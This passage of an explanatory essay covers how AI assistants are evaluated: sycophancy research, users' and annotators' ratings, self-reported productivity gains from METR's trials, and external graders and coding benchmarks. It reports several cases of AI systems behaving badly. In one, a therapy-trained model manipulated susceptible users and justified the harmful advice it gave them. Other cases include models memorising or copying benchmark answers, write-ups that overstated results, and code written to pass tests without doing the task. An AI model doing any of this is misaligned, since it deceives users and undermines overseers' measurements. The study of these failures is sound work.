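Research on newer models also suggests that ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was there before the models learned from preferences between replies. That stage raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

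*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the conflicting findings by separating two behaviours. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to a wrong answer suggested in the question, more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it. Every model with further training as an assistant gave way to such objections more often.

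A developer therefore can't assume that ratings made an assistant sycophantic, or that removing them will fix the problem. But these studies don't rule out the kind of damage seen in the simulated tasks, because they tested models trained on fixed collections of comparisons, not on repeated rounds of feedback from their own users. They also measured sycophancy with general benchmarks, and tests of that kind missed the targeted behaviour in the therapy experiment.

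### Users and annotators compared

Users and annotators differ in how much quality they can detect and how easily the assistant can influence them.

| | User | Annotator |
|---|---|---|
| What the task was for | Knows it first-hand | Has to infer it from the conversation |
| Actions outside the chat, such as a failed booking | Often can't see them | Can see them if the developer provides the records |
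| Later results | May experience them, usually after rating | Rarely learns of them |
| Stake in the verdict | Wants the problem solved, and may want to be right | Wants to be paid, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy |
| What the assistant knows about the person | The conversation, and perhaps a stored profile | Usually nothing |

Williams and colleagues stress the last row. An assistant that knows nothing about an annotator can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but with users it can learn which trick works on whom. Annotators lose some of this protection when they chat with the model themselves. Profiles can increase inappropriate agreement even without training on ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that placing a matching user profile before a question raised it by about 7 percentage points on average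 across 14 models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared the choices of users and annotators directly. They used a language model to grade how much each reply supported the user's claim, then checked whether people preferred the more supportive reply. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more supportive, minus the share in which it was less supportive.

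| Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Paid workers acting as users, in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries, in the Community Alignment data | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for support was weak overall, and often strongest where support was appropriate. But the large gap for invalid moral claims fits the worry about users, as does the effect of stakes. When a claim had more serious consequences, Arena users' preference for support rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while that of the paid workers acting as users fell from 12.5 to 2.9. People may want more support when an important claim is their own.

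But the three groups also saw different questions and replies and had different instructions, so their roles may not explain the gap. Arena users also don't perfectly represent people getting help with their work, since many visit the site to compare models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by type of claim and rebalancing it before training.

Replacing users with annotators would fix some errors and introduce others. An annotator with access to the booking records would catch a false confirmation, but might approve a valid ticket to the wrong city because the user had never mentioned which airport was closer to home.

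### When influence becomes adversarial

Suppose a developer trains an assistant only on hidden tests, and users happen to find it charming. Their ratings will be too high, but only by accident, and further training on the tests doesn't specifically reward charm. If the developer trains the assistant on the ratings instead, training does reward charm, because charm raises them. The assistant's influence on its raters is then adversarial in the broad sense described earlier, whether or not the assistant has goals of its own.

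Meta's goodbyes and the invalid commands that Cursor's Composer learned to send are crude examples. The model that treated 2% of users differently was more sophisticated, because it learned which users to influence as well as how to influence them.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by asking a trained therapy model to reason privately before it replied. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it often showed a willingness to manipulate the user for that supposed good. Openly harmful motives were rare. The training hadn't included any such reasoning, so the model was not directly rewarded for these excuses. Written reasoning also doesn't reliably reveal how a model reached its answer, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent.

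As with the spot checks discussed earlier, the assistant's intent matters mainly for testing, since the passenger has no ticket either way. Testers can expose a learned response to a cue by including that cue in the test, such as the profile of a susceptible user, but this might not catch a system that was deliberately protecting its ratings.

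## Confidence and self-reported gains

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked the help. To find out whether the help worked, companies and researchers often ask the users themselves.

Some self-reports require more information than others. People can say how sure they are of an answer using only the answer and what they know about the subject. To estimate their score on a whole task, they must also guess how often they went wrong without noticing. To estimate what the AI added, they must compare the work with how it would have gone without the AI. A programmer who fixes a bug in a payment form with an assistant in two hours knows how long the job took, but can only guess how long it would have taken alone. The assistant may have influenced that guess too, for instance by calling the bug unusually subtle.

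### Calibration

People are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence should be correct. The simplest measure of the error is

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are correct

Measuring whether a team is over- or underconfident requires ground truth, because its confidence has to be compared with the share of answers it got right. A team that reports 90% confidence is overconfident if it gets 70% right and underconfident if it gets 95% right.

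Suppose a team answers 100 questions without AI and 100 similar ones with it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Average confidence | 85% | 96% | +11 points |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 18 points | +3 points |
| Mistakes the team expects | 15 | 4 | −11 |
| Mistakes the team makes | 30 | 22 | −8 |

The team has good reason to be more confident with the AI's help, but its confidence rose by more than its accuracy. An evaluator who saw only the confidence would think that the AI had prevented almost three-quarters of the mistakes, when it prevented about a quarter. The team may also check its work too little, because with AI it makes more than five times as many mistakes as it expects, compared with twice as many without AI.

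Averages can also hide poor calibration. Suppose someone is 90% confident in half their answers and 50% confident in the rest, but gets 70% right in each half. Their average overconfidence is zero, although they are no more likely to be right when they are more confident. *Expected calibration error* detects this by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, which here is 20 points. *Discrimination* is the probability that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Both measures also need marked answers.

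### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that each of an AI's answers was correct. Each person saw 40 questions with the AI's answers and explanations. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

In one experiment, the researchers varied how certain the explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34, while the briefest version contained only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answer, even though the answer to each question stayed the same. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with average discrimination of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest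 version.

The models' explanations left out information about how likely their answers were to be correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people reading the ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a remedy by keeping only the ratings where the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's confidence then followed the AI's accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve.

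The participants' overall overconfidence is harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who reasonably expects an AI to do better than that on ordinary questions would look overconfident on this set. This doesn't explain the effect of explanation length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length.

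*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small user study, where 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Participants saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the added confidence.

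### Estimating one's own score

People who work with an AI also have to judge their own contribution. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and then asked how many they had solved. In their second study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised both groups extra money for an accurate estimate.

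| Out of 20 | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Own estimate | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT users and people without AI both overestimated their scores by almost four problems. The AI improved its users' work but not their knowledge of how well they had done. An evaluator who compared the two groups' estimates would still have put the gain at 3.5 problems, very close to the true 3.6, because a bias that is the same in both groups cancels out.

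Confidence in individual answers gives a slightly different result. Combining the reported averages puts confidence at roughly 85% with ChatGPT and 75% without, compared with accuracy of 67% and 49%. People using ChatGPT were therefore less overconfident than people working alone, the reverse of the invented example above. However, the groups may not be fully comparable, because the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly.

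The bias doesn't always cancel out. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting an AI's help to 559 people solving ten similar problems. Some saw only the AI's answer, others also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third group read the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

| Out of 10 | Answer only | With summary | Full reasoning first |
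|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

People who read the full reasoning did worse but thought they had done just as well. A company that compared these designs by users' estimates would have missed the loss. The summaries raised people's trust in the AI and made it more pleasant to use, but didn't improve their scores. Within each group, people's estimates barely correlated with their scores.

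The full reasoning may not be what lowered the scores, because it came from a different, smaller model. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but one model's explanations may still have been clearer than the other's. Each model got only five of the ten problems right, so users probably overestimate themselves less in ordinary use than they did in this test.

People can also underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and the average prediction was too low in every group. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions on average and the group with ordinary AI help by 0.53, but the differences among the five groups weren't statistically significant. Because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the task, an evaluator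 can't correct self-estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

### Less secure code and more belief in it

In most of these comparisons, the AI improved people's work or made little difference, but an early study of programmers found a worse combination of results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related programming tasks. An assistant built on OpenAI's Codex was available to 33 participants, while the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web.

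Two researchers graded the code by hand. The group with AI wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks, with mixed results on the fifth. On a task that involved adding a student's details to a database, 36% of the AI group left the program open to a well-known attack, compared with 7% of the other group. Yet on all five tasks, the AI group rated its code as more secure on average than the other group rated its own.

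Within the AI group, people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure code did. One participant, unsure about a technical requirement, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". A high rating from such a user is a sign that nobody has checked the work.

With only 14 people in the comparison group, the overall effect on security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Codex is long obsolete, so the study is weak evidence about the security of code written with current assistants. It is still a clear example of self-reports and outside grades ranking two groups in opposite orders.

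### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested people's estimates of how much AI had helped them. The study comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks they needed to do, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided whether programmers could use AI for each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

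| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured increase in time had a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Months of experience with the tools had barely changed the programmers' opinion of them.

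Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 minutes without it. A programmer who remembers the 119 minutes correctly, but believes that AI cut the time by 20%, must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The programmer is wrong only about how long the task would have taken without AI, and doing the task with AI would not correct that mistake.

These programmers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they never saw the same task done both ways, so they had little chance to learn what difference AI made. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether programmers had been accepting slower work because it was easier.

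The measured times were also self-reported, because the programmers logged their own hours. But recording how long a task took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken under other conditions, and the random assignment supplied the comparison. The researchers also used screen recordings to check that the programmers had followed the rules and to study how the programmers spent their time.

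The researchers found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and had unwritten standards, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The study did not imply that AI slows down programmers in general, and the researchers thought better tools might reverse the result even in the same setting.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

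The slowdown does not apply to current tools. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, as programmers were adopting agents that can carry out whole tasks, such as Claude Code and Codex (a newer product that shares its name with the model in the security study). The trial had 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

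METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who participated said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

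Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, for a total of 38 hours out of 100, or 38%. If the programmer withholds the four tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving in a trial will be only 10%. Random assignment can't fix this, because it only applies to the tasks that the programmer submits.

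The trial had other problems. Some programmers left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the estimates are probably too low. That depends on whether the withheld tasks were the ones where AI would have saved the most time. Programmers withheld tasks based on how much time they expected AI to save, and expectations about AI had been badly wrong in the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), gives some support to METR's view. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The expectations seem to have been partly right, though TFD chose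 the one-hour cutoff after finding that it produced a larger difference.

TFD estimated a saving of 6% across all the submitted tasks. The figure rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the relevant tasks and programmers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it did in the most favourable cases in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large saving and didn't offer 20% as a best guess. Nobody can recover the size of the effect from tasks that programmers never submitted.

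METR believes that AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Better tools don't necessarily close the gap between what programmers reported and what researchers measured in the first trial. If a new assistant halves the time a task takes and its users believe it cuts the time by 80%, they are right that it helps but overestimate the saving by 30 percentage points. However, the 2025 gap of about 40 points doesn't justify discounting reports about newer tools, because nobody has measured the gap for them.

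### The case for asking anyway

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value meant how much more useful work a person produced with it. The median worker reported working three times as fast. The median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

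A speedup can overstate the gain in value even when people estimate the time correctly. In an example adapted from METR, someone spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on their usual work and 4 hours using AI to build a small website that would otherwise have taken 120 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so they worked 3.9 times as fast. But they would never have spent three weeks on that website, and it may be worth very little to them or their employer.

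METR argues that each way of measuring AI's effects has different limitations. Benchmarks are easy to repeat but may not represent real work. Randomised trials are expensive, and the cost rises as working without AI becomes more burdensome. Records of ordinary use cover many people and tasks, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from differences in who uses it. Surveys are cheap, can cover many kinds of work, and are easy to run inside AI companies. Researchers can also use them to ask about things that would be very hard to measure otherwise, such as the most impressive thing someone has seen an AI do.

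METR also doubts some of the answers. It looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see public results of the work, it concluded that the person had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected, or overcorrected, their estimates. Their work may also have been different.

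Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may have had unusual experience with AI or strong opinions about it. Their answers to different questions were moderately consistent, but someone who misjudges how much AI helps can make the same mistake in every answer.

The survey may be more useful for tracking change. Its median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. If people exaggerate by a constant factor, the growth in these figures could be right even though each figure is too high. But all three came from a single survey, so the 2025 figure depends on respondents' memory. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would remove that problem and let it compare their predictions with their later reports. It also recommends asking managers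 or people who study productivity, who might judge the gains with less bias.

### Goodhart's law and self-reports

The seven largest claims in METR's survey illustrate the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A company that copies the working methods of its most enthusiastic employees will usually be disappointed, because it has also selected for overestimates.

The causal form arises when a developer tries to improve work by raising users' confidence. Fernandes and colleagues compared ChatGPT users with people working alone, and found that more confident ChatGPT users tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.28. However, making users more confident may not raise their scores. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

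Self-reported gains are especially vulnerable to the extremal form. Programmers who fixed similar bugs by hand last month have some basis for estimating how long the next one would take without AI. After a year of giving such work to an agent, they have much less, and they may have none for projects they would never have attempted alone. Reported gains are likely to be largest for this kind of work, where people know least about how long it would take without AI.

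Employees whose managers expect AI to make them faster have a reason to say that it does, which makes the adversarial form possible. An assistant trained on reported time savings could raise its reward by saving time or by falsely telling users that a job would have taken them three days without it. Users would find the false estimate hard to catch, because checking it would mean redoing the job without AI. None of these studies trained a model on reported time savings, so how readily an assistant would learn to mislead users this way is unknown.

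## Ground truth and external graders

An evaluator who doesn't trust users' scores can check the work against a known answer or ask someone else to grade it. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they assess a new diagnostic test, and they have a rule that also applies to AI.

### A rule from medical testing

Researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a *reference standard*, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. The reference standard must not include the test's own result. If it does, this causes *incorporation bias*, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

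*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a critique of research on police drug testing, gives an example. Suppose researchers want to know whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures need surgery, and their reference standard is whether the patient had surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the X-ray and the decision tend to agree even if the X-ray is a poor guide.

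Knowing the result can also distort a separate check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes *diagnostic review bias*, in which someone who knows the new test was positive searches the reference scan more carefully for signs of disease.

An assistant's claim that its repair works is like a test result. Suppose an assistant makes 100 repairs and says that all of them work, but only 80 do. A colleague reads these claims before checking the repairs, believes half of the false ones, and so records 90 working repairs. The assistant's claims then look 90% accurate instead of 80%. Checking another 10,000 repairs the same way would still give about 90%. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a 2026 review, found this problem in the studies it tried to combine, and concluded that no statistical adjustment could restore the missing independence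 between the test result and the check.

Hiding the result from graders can also lead to errors. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* is the plan for a study of two kinds of scan. No single test settles the diagnosis, so a panel of doctors decides. If the panel sees the scans under study, the scans will look too accurate, but without them the panel may misdiagnose some patients. Likewise, a grader who can't see an assistant's explanation may miss the only good reason for an odd-looking line of code.

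One compromise is to reveal the information in stages. In *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, a panel first decides whether a patient has heart failure without seeing the information under test, then sees some of it and says whether it makes a difference. A programmer could grade a code change in the same way, once before reading the assistant's explanation and once after. The difference measures how much the explanation changed the programmer's grade, but not whether it made the grade more accurate. The METRIC researchers judged this approach impractical for a study as large as theirs because it takes so much time and staff.

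### Independence from the conversation, the explanation and the work

The AI can still influence external graders, though in fewer ways than it can influence the user.

| Who or what grades | Took part in the conversation | Reads the AI's explanation | Can be swayed by how the work looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague who gets the code and the AI's summary | No | Yes | Yes |
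| An expert who gets only the code | No | No | Yes |
| A hidden test that runs the code | No | No | No |

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, tested whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, but their write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI avoided this exaggeration by measuring the gain, whereas anyone grading the write-ups would have repeated it.

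Persuasive work can mislead even a grader who has never spoken to the AI, because the grader still has to look at the work. An essay can be fluent but wrong, and a program can have neat comments that describe what it was supposed to do rather than what it does. The time-limited evaluators who approved more wrong answers after RLHF had not taken part in a conversation either. Neat comments don't affect the result of a hidden test, but a program can still be written to pass the test without doing the intended task.

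Graders can also depend on the company whose product they are grading. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. The arrangement gives the developer some say over what readers learn, though it gives the model no way to influence the grade.

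### Known answers and hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on a reported issue that somebody later fixed. The AI gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the flawed ones. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems had errors.

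The true figure was higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% turned out to have serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name would fail.
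- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited 138 problems that were difficult for its model. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is 16% of the full 500, and an audit of the other 362 could only raise that share.

Flawed tests of this kind make an honest model look worse than it is, while memorized answers make a model look better. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the human fixes or problem descriptions, so they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.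 The tests were independent of any conversation with a user, but the model's training data had included the answers.

Models can also look up answers during the test, so Epoch AI deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, from its rankings after some models copied solutions from project histories.

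OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Some of these passes may be real successes, because a model can guess what an unreasonable test requires. Others may be incomplete fixes that passed because the tests check too little.

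Weak tests do more harm when more of the work is wrong. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 10% of faulty ones. If 80 out of 100 programs are correct, 82 will pass, and 98% of those will be correct. On harder tasks, where only 20 are correct, the same tests will pass 28, and only 71% of those will be correct. This is a form of extremal Goodhart, and it gets worse if an assistant can keep submitting programs until one passes.

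Varying the problems makes memorised answers less useful. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark for human-AI teams in which software generates new tasks from 45 templates, changing details such as function names and the amount of data. A separate script adapts the checks to each version. An assistant could still learn the templates.

Some tasks have no answer that everyone accepts. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about subjective matters such as morality, humour and social situations. Each question had one official answer, which people agreed with 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," was officially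 labelled "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. An assistant trained to match such labels would score well by learning the opinions of whoever wrote them.

### Blinded experts

Experts can grade work that has no single right answer, such as a legal brief or a sales presentation. In GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations compare an AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. This keeps prejudice for or against AI, or a conversation with it, from influencing the grades. A single comparison takes more than an hour on average, and OpenAI calls this kind of grading "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

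Experts also disagree. In the original GDPval study, two experts who judged the same pair gave the same verdict about 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, that is the rate to expect if each expert is independently right 82% of the time. A majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time. But adding experts helps this much only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they all favor elegant slides, a larger panel will too, and an AI that learns to make elegant slides will beat a more accurate rival.

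The best-informed graders may be people who have already done the work. A Princeton-based project called CRUX asked AI agents to work on unpublished research questions and had the original researchers grade the results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the researchers rejected the agents' results. These graders knew the subject as well as any user could and had no stake in the agents' success, but they may have preferred their own approach. The method also requires experts who have an answer they haven't yet published, so it will never cover many tasks.

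Blinding can also fail. An expert who has seen a lot of AI writing may recognise it, and a human-AI team's work often contains traces of both human and AI writing. To check this, an evaluator can ask graders to guess who produced each piece. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

### Maintainers and other people downstream

The people who receive a piece of work often have the strongest reason to judge it carefully. In open-source software, a *maintainer* decides whether to merge a proposed change into a project and has to deal with the consequences. The company Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmarks to capture this judgment.

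*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers write the tasks and the criteria, and software then applies them, so maintainers don't read each AI's attempt. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Some criteria are *blockers*, which check for flaws that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and every other change receives a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

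One task shows what this adds to ordinary tests. The task is to add a new function that prints all warnings, including long ones that run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to use the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is identical, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass it. The maintainer made this a blocker because if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go to the new place.

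Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a similar part, and a good solution has to fix both. A user who knows about only one of the bugs would probably be happy with a solution that fixes just that one. Claude Opus 5.5 led the initial results with 45.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

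The share of Fable's changes that passed every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher, because a change that passes them all can still lose points for style. Maintainers might merge a different share, depending on how well the criteria reflect their judgment.

Cognition took several steps to make the criteria hard to cheat. Each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a good score for bad work. The author then writes an unusual but valid solution to check that it passes. When an AI adds its own tests, the benchmark runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. A language model can also adapt the hidden tests to fit a solution, so that good work doesn't fail over a function's name, but this requires trusting the model to edit the tests.

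One reason for caution is that Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin. It also keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them, which makes its claims hard to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues also describe their headline 81% improvement over older benchmarks in two ways, once as fewer bad solutions accepted and once as fewer errors of both kinds.

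A real merge doesn't prove that a change is good either. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the merged versions, including a security hole in one. Maintainers are busy, and an assistant that describes its change convincingly can influence them as it influences users. Customers are in a similar position when they judge a reply before they know whether it solved their problem.

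### AI judges

A language model can grade thousands of pieces of work for less than an expert charges to grade one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two replies over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

They also found that when they padded replies by repeating a list's items in different words, two of the three models they tested preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own replies, but the data were too limited to be sure. All these models are long obsolete. The large gap between GPT-4 and the others suggests that better judges can resist crude padding, but they may not resist subtler tricks, especially if training rewards an assistant for finding them.

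In OpenAI's more recent review of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents examined the tasks that a first filter had flagged, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately. They formed their own view before they saw the AI's analysis, much like the panel in the heart-failure study.

| Share of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks | AI agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
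| Judged broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Main fault is tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The two reviews broadly agreed about how bad the benchmark was. But the AI-assisted review found less than half as many cases as the other where tests checked too little, which lets bad work pass. The engineers may have been too strict, and neither review covered tasks that the first filter had missed.

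An AI judge can also make the same mistakes as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an assistant misunderstands a tax rule, a judge trained on similar text may misunderstand it too and approve the result. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

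Giving the judge more evidence helps, because a judge that can run the code can check a paper's claims. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined research papers written by AI and concluded that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A different review that also considered the material behind each paper found three kinds of failure.

### The user's verdict and an outside verdict on the same work

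Some studies collect verdicts from both the user and outside graders. An early framework for this was HALIE, which Lee and co-authors at Stanford published in 2022. It separated the views of the person using a language model from those of third parties, and the quality of the result from the experience of producing it. The researchers applied it to four models and five tasks, including crosswords and summarising text, and found that the models that performed best alone didn't always work best with people.

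As described earlier, Imai and colleagues compared users' ratings with a rubric, and Perry and colleagues tested code security. Both studies found that users' judgments can differ from outside judgments.

*Sandwiching* is a related method, which Cotra proposed in 2021 to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The AI is more capable than the non-experts who use it but less capable than a group of experts, who take no part in the work. The non-experts try to get the best possible work out of the AI, and the result is then graded using the experts' knowledge. If the users and the AI have led each other into a mistake, the experts can catch it.

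In 2022, Bowman and co-authors tested people on difficult exam questions and on questions about long stories they had too little time to read. The answers were already known, so no expert had to grade in person. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working alone. This is encouraging because it shows users can sometimes correct an AI that knows more than they do. But the researchers could tell this had happened only because they had the answers.

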